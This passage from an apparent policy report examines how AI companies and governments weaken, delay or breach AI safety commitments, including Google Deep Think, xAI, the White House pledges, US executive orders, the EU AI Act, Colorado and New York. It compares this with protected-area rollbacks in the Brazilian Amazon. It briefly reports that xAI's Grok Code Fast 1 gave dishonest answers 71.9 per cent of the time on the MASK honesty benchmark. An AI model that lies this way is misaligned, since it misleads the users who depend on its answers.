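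When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Those evaluations had appeared three months earlier in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When asked again, Google said that it had also "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these showed the update was safe to launch. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary written soon afterwards, describes Google's corrected position, which was that the increase in capability did not trigger the framework, but that Google had run extra tests anyway and would share them shortly.

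A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a short report on a model's abilities and safety. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, so that Google spent that week pointing to evaluations of the previous model. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. Google DeepMind's list of *Model cards* includes a separate card for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but none dated between 17 December 2025 and 19 February 2026.

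The benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they look. The lower score is from the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, not the previous version of Deep Think, so the gap probably overstates how much the update improved performance. ARC-AGI-2 also does not test knowledge of weapons or hacking. But the clause about "a material increase in performance" is not limited to dangerous abilities, and Google did not publicly explain why such a high score did not count as one.

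If Google ran the full set of evaluations before the launch, it can be criticized only for not publishing them promptly. If it ran only a few checks, it may have skipped tests that its framework required. Calvin pointed out that companies attract criticism when they publish their risks and may escape it by publishing nothing.

### xAI and Grok Code Fast 1

In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty benchmark. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that benchmark. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

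This reasoning has some merit, because people rely less on a coding tool for honest answers to general questions. But a coding model often acts on its own inside a user's software, and Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater there. The rule, as Gallagher describes it, made no exception for coding models. If xAI had written one into the framework a week earlier, readers could have judged the exception before the company had a product to exempt.

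This is the simplest of the three disputes, because the policy set a numerical limit and the model exceeded it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just within the limit, and then dropped the limit in June 2026.

### Missed deadlines

In late 2025, four of the Seoul signatories had still not published the safety frameworks due that February. It is less clear whether xAI met the deadline. The company published a draft in February, but Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders and counts the fuller August version as six months late. A signatory can therefore meet the deadline with a document that contains little of what it promised.

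Companies have also been late with safety reports on individual models. On 2 April 2025 Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later it had not published one. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool. Fortune compared these delays with the companies' promises to governments. Researchers can still learn from a late report, but until it appears, people must decide whether to use the model without it. A missed deadline is easy to prove if the promise included a date, because anyone can check whether the report has been published.

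### The White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest check on whether companies kept their promises. It scored the fifteen companies that signed the White House pledges in 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own words, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had met.

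Two of the researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator independently. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the pledges caused much of the disagreement.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed in September averaged 45. Scores also varied widely between pledges:

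| Pledge | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, which inflated the average; the other half averaged 84% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government |
| Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
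| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero and none had full marks |

In one passage the researchers give 22.9 per cent for the protection of weights, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure. Every company described its models' capabilities, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

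A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only the pledge on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed what any company did.

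OpenAI received no point for an insider threat programme, but its GPT-5.3-Codex system card, published thirteen months after the study's cut-off, mentions "Insider-Risk programs" among the company's security measures. OpenAI may have created them after the cut-off, or it may already have had them but not mentioned them in public. The same uncertainty applies to many of the other zero scores.

### Why comparing texts is not enough

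OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had not changed since April 2025 when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, so a tracker that only compared versions of the framework would have recorded nothing. For xAI, such a tracker would have recorded the honesty threshold in August 2025 and its removal in June 2026, but not the model that exceeded the threshold in between.

OpenAI's note about ambiguity is especially easy to miss because OpenAI published it in a report on one model. In practice the note worked much like an amendment, since it meant that readers should expect protections against misalignment in fewer cases than the table implied. OpenAI said it would make its meaning more explicit in later versions of the framework. If it does, anyone comparing the texts will date the change to that version, months or years after OpenAI began to apply the narrower reading.

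A breach is harder to prove than a revision. An outsider must establish what the rule meant, that it covered the product in question, and what the company did. OpenAI disclosed much of what it had done, so the remaining dispute was over what its rule meant. With Deep Think, outsiders did not know for certain which model was running or what tests Google had completed. For many of the White House pledges, they have almost no evidence of what the companies did.

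The company usually holds that evidence and also decides whether its model has reached a threshold. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But no independent body rules on such questions before a release. Critics who rely on published reports will also find more apparent breaches at companies that publish more.

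Conservationists face a similar problem with paper parks, where nobody enforces the law. But outsiders can often detect the damage without the managers' help, for example by finding cleared forest in satellite images. A missing safeguard inside an AI company leaves no such trace, so outsiders may learn of it only if the company discloses it or if a failure reaches someone else's computers, as it did at Hugging Face.

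## How governments weaken, delay or repeal AI safety rules

A government usually has to weaken a rule in public, by signing an order, passing an amendment or publishing a new start date. Outsiders can therefore find these decisions more easily than a changed footnote in a company's safety framework, and officials often give reasons for them. The effect can still be hard to judge, because a duty may stay in the law but start years late, or a testing agency may lose its director and its permission to publish while keeping its task.

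### Revoking an executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", powerful general models that could also help someone cause serious harm. The companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

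Biden set provisional thresholds so that the duties could start before the Commerce Department wrote its own. The duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on red-teaming, companies also had to report any tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

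President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he gave a single reason for cancelling all the orders it listed. He wrote that the previous administration had embedded "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in every agency, and his first examples were diversity programmes and border policy. Critics of Order 14110 had objected more specifically. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticised Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on national defence, to impose testing and reporting duties on AI developers.

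The revocation of Biden's order withdrew the instruction to collect reports on training, weights, red-team tests and computing clusters. It had less effect on a planned duty for cloud-computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, because the order had only told the Secretary to propose regulations that would create that duty.

Trump later created a voluntary scheme that covers some of the same ground. Under Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, the government asks developers to give it 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure operators. The review focuses on the model's hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Washington Technology's *Trump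 signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the order explicitly rules out licensing, and that an earlier outline had allowed 90 days for the review. Because that outline never took effect, the cut to 30 days did not weaken an existing rule.

The administration finished the details of the scheme in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not compare them with the 2023 duties. The government also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, but that intervention does not require any developer to report its next model.

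### Postponing the EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI that controls a safety feature in a product. These requirements are separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

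The Commission wanted to link the start date to the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, which were not ready. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties for stand-alone systems would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidelines were available, and those for AI built into regulated products twelve months after. If the standards were still missing, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

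The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the link to standards and made the two backstop dates fixed, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). This delayed the start for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into products by a year from 2 August 2027, the date set by Article 113 of the original Act. Companies can now plan around fixed dates, but the duties can no longer begin early if the standards are ready early.

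The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and the amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendments also narrowed the Act. It no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission can add AI requirements to the separate machinery law. Where other product laws contain similar requirements, the Commission can limit the Act's application to avoid duplication, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

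Other parts of the package made the Act stricter by banning new categories of AI and giving the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office's full enforcement role still began on 2 August 2026, the date ComplexDiscovery had reported as unchanged. This matters more for catastrophic risk than the delay does, because the AI Office supervises the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

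### How Colorado replaced a law before it took effect

In May 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, education and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in the 2025 regular session, and in a special session they agreed only to delay the law until June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A working group that included legislators and officials from the governor's office then tried to reach an agreement.

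Meanwhile, xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the Act's constitutionality, and a federal court suspended its enforcement in April 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed a bipartisan replacement, SB 26-189. The 2024 Act will therefore never take effect, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes.

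The table draws on DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) and a comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | None |
| Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Required | None |
| Tools covered | Those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in one | Those that "materially influence" a consequential decision |
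| Liability | Joint, so one company could have to pay for all the harm | According to fault, with developers liable only for uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract |
| Detailed rules from the state | Optional | Mandatory |
| Start date | February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Colorado abolished the first two duties and relaxed the rules on liability. DLA Piper also describes the new law as narrower in scope. How much narrower depends on the meaning of "materially influence", which the state's detailed rules may settle.

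Colorado's experience shows why a postponed duty may never take effect. Companies can lawfully ignore the duty until its start date, and those that have put off spending on compliance have a reason to ask for more time. Opponents can keep predicting high costs, and supporters have no results yet to answer them with. Each delay also gives opponents another legislative session, and sometimes another election, in which to seek repeal. A legislature can also more easily cancel a duty that nobody has yet relied on.

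A delay can also exempt some products permanently. Under Article 111 of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, most high-risk systems on the market before the requirements take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If the cutoff for that exemption moves with the start date, a company that sells a hiring tool in early 2027 might never have to meet the requirements for it.

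### Amending New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it the following year. She objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1 in January and the assembly passed it in March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

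The December text covered developers based on how much they spent on computing power. The amendment limits the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as California does. A well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it earns much revenue could have been covered by the December text, but will escape most of the duties under the amendment. According to Morrison Foerster, the December text allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendment cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Enforcement will now begin in January 2027.

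New York narrowed the law and relaxed its penalties, but it also created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator with power to write further rules. The office can add detail without a new vote in the legislature, so its rules could eventually offset some of the weakening.

The final law requires less of developers than the text Hochul signed in December, but more than New York required before then, when it had no such law. Whether the amendment counts as a weakening therefore depends on the starting point. Developers never had to comply with the December text, and Hochul signed it only because legislators had promised to change it.

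### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the United States, federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Trump tried to reduce state regulation with Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were "more than minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list those laws, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that some states were regulating beyond their borders, and that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

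A president cannot cancel a state law by order. A court must strike it down, or Congress must override it by statute. The Justice Department's challenge in Colorado may have added to the pressure for a rewrite, but legislators there had been trying to change the Act since 2025, before Trump signed his order. The order has not stopped other states from proposing rules. The News International, citing the research group Future of Privacy Forum, reported in June 2026 that states had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

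The White House also took its case to Congress, with a set of recommendations in March 2026 called the National Policy Framework for AI. Like the December order, these recommendations overrode no state law. Two proposals in Congress would do so:

- In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law instead, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.
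- In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of an unsafe one. A company could challenge such a decision in court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators had not published a text.

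Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026, so California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still stood. If the Senate bill fails, the state laws will remain, and Congress will not have weakened a safety rule, because the new federal duties never existed. If it passes, it will remove state duties and create federal ones that may be stricter, so a record of the change would have to show both the duties removed and the duties added.

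### Changes to the safety institutes

The US and British governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop reported that its main role seemed largely unchanged, since it would still evaluate models' capabilities and vulnerabilities. But it also became responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

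The centre suffered larger losses in 2026, with no change in the law. In April the administration removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, who said that officials told the centre in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put Order 14409 into effect. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to explain the change of directors, the reported block on assessments and the reported removal of documents about testing agreements with companies.

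By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent director. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Some critics fear this could lead officials to alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

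The same story's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad. The news list of NIST, the centre's parent agency, includes recent draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users, which is open for comment until February 2027, and assessments of Chinese models from the summer of 2026. It includes no comparable recent reports on American models. If the centre still tests those models, the public cannot learn from the results, although the government and the developers may.

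Britain changed its institute's mandate more openly. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's scope but kept its work on dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 the institute and the American centre published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

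A government can weaken an institute in this way without amending any rule, leaving it much like a paper park. In June 2026 a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish the American centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Passing the bill would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself guarantee a larger budget or the freedom to publish.

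### The reasons for loosening the rules

Missing standards are a good reason to delay some duties. A law may require a hiring tool to be accurate, but without a standard, a company may not know which tests will satisfy a regulator. This argument supports the Commission's original proposal better than the version the EU adopted, in which the dates no longer depend on the standards. If the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, companies could use the same argument to ask for another delay.

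Opponents of Colorado's 2024 Act relied more on arguments about cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies warned the Act would drive business out of the state. Impact assessments and risk programmes do cost money, but the companies that gave the warning would have had to pay for them, and nobody can check whether they were right because the Act never took effect.

The cost argument is a weaker justification for New York's lower penalties, because a company that obeys the law pays no penalty under either version. Hochul's complaint about vague wording partly answers this objection, since a developer that cannot tell what the law requires may break it by accident. Clearer wording would address that problem without cutting the maximum fine by nine tenths.

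Conflicting state laws are a problem for a company that offers the same model in every state, and a single federal standard would solve it. New York and California reduced the conflict between their laws without Congress, though partly by weakening the stricter law to bring it closer to the milder one. A federal law that overrode state laws but imposed weak duties, or none, would spare companies the conflict but leave the public with less protection than the states provide now.

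Governments have also added duties while loosening others. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, found that most risk management was still voluntary but that a few jurisdictions had begun to require it by law. The safety-framework laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all came after Biden's order, require more public disclosure than the order did. But under the order, the federal government would have learned of a powerful model while its developer was still planning the training.

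## Resource pressure and the rollback of protected areas

Companies and governments usually give reasons for loosening an AI rule, but outsiders have little data to test those reasons against because most of the rules are only a few years old. Protected areas have a longer record, so researchers can compare those that lost protection with those that kept it and check whether demand for the land and its resources explains the difference.

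### The global record

Golden Kroner and colleagues found that governments in 73 countries enacted at least 3,749 rollbacks of protected areas between 1892 and 2018. Nearly three quarters of these (2,705) were downgrades, which allowed more activity inside an area without changing its boundary. Another 698 were downsizings, which shrank the area, and 346 were degazettements, which ended its protection entirely. The rollbacks removed about 520,000 square kilometres from protection and relaxed the rules in another 1.66 million.

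Most of the recorded changes are recent. Of the 3,710 with known dates, 2,898 (78 per cent) happened in 2000 or later, and 2,398 (about 65 per cent) in 2008 or later. The paper prints these two counts the wrong way round, which would put more changes in the shorter period than in the longer one that includes it. Governments also created many more protected areas over the same decades, and a single decision can add many changes to the count. Legal acts that affected several areas at once accounted for 89 per cent of the changes. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that governments became more hostile to conservation.

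The researchers also recorded each event's proximate cause, meaning the government's immediate purpose in relaxing the protection. Of the 3,015 events they could classify, 62 per cent served industrial-scale extraction and development, which includes mining, oil and gas, forestry, large farms and infrastructure. Infrastructure was by far the largest part, with 1,339 events. Another 28 per cent arose from local needs and claims, such as rural settlement and subsistence harvesting. When events with an unclear cause are included, the industrial events make up about half of the total of 3,749.

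Counting only enacted rollbacks also understates resource pressure, because many attempts fail. In the United States, industrial development was the reason for only 34 of the 269 enacted rollbacks, but for 99 per cent of the proposals that the government introduced after 2000. Supporters of a rollback can keep trying after each defeat, and only one attempt has to pass. Congress approved oil and gas development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in 2017, after 114 unsuccessful proposals over thirty years.

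Governments later reversed 24 per cent of the rollbacks worldwide and offset 5 per cent by adding protection elsewhere. In the Amazonian countries, the share reversed was 67 per cent. Colombia and Peru had changed national laws to allow mining, farming and infrastructure in many areas at once, and later undid many of those changes, although restoring legal protection doesn't bring back forest cleared in the meantime.

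*Protected Areas Under Threat* (2025), a study of Myanmar, cites a newer total of 4,962 events in 78 countries between 1892 and 2021. That figure appears to include proposals as well as enacted changes, so the difference from 3,749 does not measure growth since 2018. The records are also incomplete. A search of Myanmar's archives and official notices for the study found 73 enacted downsizings, while the global database had one event for the country. Qin and colleagues noted in 2019 that systematic studies existed for only 13 of the 73 countries with recorded events. A country may therefore have few entries because its parks are stable or because nobody has searched its archives.

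Even a complete list of causes would cover only the areas that lost protection. If most parks had valuable resources nearby, most of the parks that governments cut would have them too, so the list could not show whether those resources raised the risk of losing protection.

### How bargaining might decide which areas lose land

*What Drives the Erasure of Protected Areas?* (Keles, Delacote and colleagues, 2020) treats each decision as a bargain between two government agencies. A development agency wants the land for uses such as farming or dams, and an environment agency wants to keep it protected. The outcome for each area is either no change or a reduction in size, which covers both downsizing and degazettement.

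The development agency cares about the opportunity cost of protection, which is the profit people give up because the land is protected. This cost is high for fertile land beside a road. The agency gains nothing by opening land that nobody could farm or mine at a profit, because protecting that land has no opportunity cost.

The environment agency's loss depends on the land's ecological value and on the chance that somebody would clear the land if it were unprotected. If a forest is too remote to be worth cutting, removing its legal status does little immediate damage. The chance of clearing rises with the profit from it, so both agencies tend to care most about the same places.

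The last step allows for protection that doesn't work. Where people have already cleared the land illegally, developers gain less from a change in the law, and the environment agency has less left to save. The model reduces both stakes by the same proportion. With the symbols simplified, the formulas are:

Development agency's gain = δ × σ × (1 − q)

Environment agency's loss = V × p(σ) × (1 − q)

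Here σ is the opportunity cost, and δ is the weight the development agency gives it. V is the ecological value, p(σ) is the chance that the area would be cleared without protection, and q is the proportion already lost to illegal damage.

The following example uses invented numbers, with δ set at 1.

| Invented park | σ | p(σ) | V | q | Development gain | Environmental loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
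| Beside a road, intact | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Beside a road, mostly cleared | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 25 | 20 |
| Remote, intact | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The development agency would most like to open the intact park beside the road. If the environment agency had to give up one of the two roadside parks, it would choose the mostly cleared one, because it would lose 20 instead of 80. Damage lowers both agencies' stakes by three quarters, so the ratio between them stays the same. The formulas alone therefore can't predict which park will go, because that depends on which agency has more influence. Keles and colleagues use the parks that governments actually cut to infer who had bargaining power.

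They tested the model on the Brazilian Amazon, comparing 51 protected areas that faced size reductions between 2006 and 2015 with more than 280 that did not. The 51 include proposed as well as enacted reductions, because they were studying attempts to remove protection. They left out downgrades, reasoning that allowing some local use can reduce conflict and occasionally improve protection. This is a reasonable choice for the Amazon, but the test therefore has little bearing on downgrades, which make up nearly three quarters of the global record.

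### Costly protections attract pressure

The researchers could not directly measure the profit that each protected area prevented, so they used travel costs as a stand-in. Goods from a remote farm are expensive to move, which lowers the profit from clearing the land. The areas that faced reductions were on average 56 kilometres from the nearest road, compared with 85 for the others. After the researchers controlled for other characteristics, the odds of a reduction fell by about a tenth for every ten kilometres farther from a road.

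Distance from a city is harder to interpret, because it affects enforcement as well as profit. People have more reason to clear land illegally near a city, but inspectors can also reach that land more easily. Keles and colleagues illustrate the two possibilities with a simple calculation where profit falls steadily from 10 at the city to 0 at the edge of the region. If good enforcement keeps the nearby parks intact and illegal damage increases with distance, each agency's stake falls from 10 at the city to 2.5 halfway out. If illegal clearing has instead destroyed the parks near the city, the stake is zero there and peaks at 2.5 halfway out.

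The researchers found more illegal clearing inside parks far from cities, which points to the first possibility. If so, the environment agency should have defended the parks near cities most strongly, but governments reduced those parks more often. The researchers conclude that development interests had real bargaining power.

This inference is weaker than the finding about roads. The extra clearing in remote parks appears when the researchers measure the total area cleared, but not consistently when they measure it as a share of each park. The effect of cities on reductions appears only when the analysis lets it change with distance, and it disappears among strictly protected parks and among federally run parks. The effect of roads holds in both groups.

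In the main analysis, doubling an area's size also raised the odds of a reduction by roughly 30 per cent. *Why do we lose protected areas?* (Symes, Rao and colleagues, 2015) had already found that larger areas in the tropics and subtropics were more likely to undergo a rollback. It covers 342 enacted events in 44 countries over 110 years. Size and local population density together raised the probability further. According to Asian Scientist's *What Is Driving The Loss Of Protected Areas?*, this combined effect was clear for downsizing but not for downgrading or degazettement.

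The two groups explain the effect of size differently. Symes and colleagues argue that governments have an economic motive to cut large areas because their opportunity costs are higher. Keles and colleagues emphasise that large areas are expensive to patrol. A simpler possibility is that a large park is more likely to contain a dam site, a mineral deposit or a village. All three explanations predict that large parks will lose land more often, so the correlation can't distinguish between them. Altitude fits the economic explanation less well, because Symes and colleagues found a slightly higher risk in mountainous areas, where the land is often poor for farming.

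Uneven archives could distort a comparison across 44 countries, since a country that keeps good records will appear to cut more parks. Kuempel, Chauvenet and colleagues (2021) reused the method in *Predicted protected area downsizing impedes conservation progress across terrestrial ecoregions*, and explain that the model deals with this by giving each country its own baseline rate of rollback. It then estimates how size, accessibility, population and farming profits change the risk from that baseline. Symes and colleagues also tested whether missing records for small or thinly populated areas would change their results, and found that they would not. These checks make a false pattern less likely, but unrecorded events are still missing from the data.

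Resource pressure also affects where governments create parks. Keles and colleagues point out that opposition to new parks pushes them towards remote land with little commercial value. The most profitable land may never become a park, so studies of rollbacks measure the pressure only on land where governments managed to create parks.

All these studies are observational. Nobody assigned roads or mineral deposits to parks at random, and a government that plans to develop a region may build a road there first. Keles and colleagues partly guarded against this by measuring each area's characteristics at the start, mostly between 2000 and 2005, so that the later reductions could not have affected them. As a result, their measures miss later economic changes. The researchers mention that the price of forest land in Brazil doubled between 2010 and 2012, which would have raised the opportunity cost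 of many parks, but the distance to the nearest road in 2006 doesn't reflect that.

### Failed protections are easier to give up

Areas that had already lost forest were also more likely to face reductions. Keles and colleagues found that each doubling of the area cleared between 2000 and 2005 raised the odds of a reduction by about 17 to 25 per cent. This is their most consistent result, and it holds in the high-pressure region known as the arc of deforestation, in strict and mixed-use parks, and in state and federal parks.

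They take it as a sign that conservation interests also had some influence. In their model, developers gain less from opening damaged land, so a development agency free to decide alone would have chosen intact forest. An environment agency that had to give up some land would have given up the damaged parks.

Tesfaw, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Land-use and land-cover change shape the sustainability and impacts of protected areas*, had reached a similar conclusion in Rondônia, a heavily deforested state in the western Brazilian Amazon. They called a protected area ineffective if it was losing forest about as fast as nearby land. Ineffective areas were more likely to lose their legal status altogether, and losing it caused little or no extra deforestation. In some cases, governments strengthened the protection of ineffective portions instead.

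In Bertazzo (2018), *Deforested areas in the Amazon vulnerable to loss of legal protections*, two of the researchers describe how Rondônia abolished protected areas in two waves, mainly for hydropower in 2010 and for rural settlements in 2014. Deforested parts lost their protection while some intact parts gained more, "presumably in exchange". Michael Mascia, who helped develop the concept of PADDD, said this pattern suggested bargaining, because developers acting alone would have picked sites for their commercial value, whether or not the protection was working, and conservationists acting alone would have kept all the protections.

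The word "presumably" matters because the researchers inferred these deals from the results and did not observe any negotiations. Other explanations also fit. The researchers assume that developers have less to gain from land that is already cleared, which makes sense for a logging company. But a family living illegally in a park may gain a great deal from a change in the law, because it could then stay without fear of eviction. Rural settlement was the main reason for the 2014 wave, so some of the most deforested areas may have lost protection because the people living there pressed for it. That would be evidence of pressure from settlers rather than influence by conservationists. Because reductions came in waves, the 51 in the larger study were not 51 independent decisions, so its results are less certain than the sample size suggests.

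The data also provide little support for the model's treatment of ecological value. If the environment agency fought hardest for the most valuable parks, areas with many endemic species (species found nowhere else) should have been safer. After Keles and colleagues accounted for differences between states, the number of endemic species made no detectable difference. However, a species count is a crude measure of value, and the analysis may have had too few reductions to detect a modest effect.

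Valuable land in a park attracts people who clear it illegally, and if the government doesn't stop them, the damage weakens the case for keeping the park protected. Removing the protection can then reward the people who broke the law. Rodrigo Medeiros, another of the Rondônia researchers, thinks officials are too quick to dismiss damaged parks. In Mongabay's *Protected areas with deforestation more likely to lose status in Brazilian state* (2018), Medeiros points out that protected areas also store carbon and provide clean air and fresh water, which decision-makers often overlook. Mascia worries that each removal makes the next one easier, even when the government adds protection somewhere else. If that continued, conservationists would eventually be defending only the last intact fragments.

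### Whether the cuts led to more deforestation

If governments mostly remove protections that have already failed, the removals may do little further harm. Keles, Pfaff and Mascia (2023), in *Does the Selective Erasure of Protected Areas Raise Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon?*, tested this with satellite data on forest loss. They argue that removing a protection increases clearing only if it was stopping people who wanted to clear the land.

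The researchers examined 147,041 sample points protected in 2008, of which 3,369 lay in areas that lost land between 2009 and 2012. They matched points with similar terrain, market access and histories of forest loss, then compared changes in the rate of clearing where protection ended and where it continued. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The researchers ran it separately in three states because the demand for land differed so much between them.

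Removing protection had no measurable effect on deforestation through 2015 in either Roraima or Pará. In Roraima, few people wanted to clear the forest. Pressure to clear it was higher in Pará, but the protected areas that the government reduced there had been preventing less clearing than the ones it kept.

Rondônia had the most pressure and the most varied results. Between 2001 and 2008, the areas that would later lose protection lost 22.1 per cent of their tree cover, compared with 0.6 per cent in those that kept it. Many of the reduced areas had been losing forest about as fast as unprotected land, and this continued after the legal change. No area that kept its protection had lost forest as quickly, so the researchers had no suitable match for these areas. They instead relied on the areas' similarity to unprotected land to conclude that removing protection made no difference there.

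A smaller group of reduced areas in Rondônia had been protecting their forest well. After they lost protection, the annual chance that a forested point would be cleared rose by about 0.8 percentage points. That is a large increase, since the areas that kept their protection had lost only 0.6 per cent of their forest in total over eight years. The paper gives the increase as 0.008 per cent, but the outcome is a yes-or-no measure, so a coefficient of 0.008 means 0.8 percentage points.

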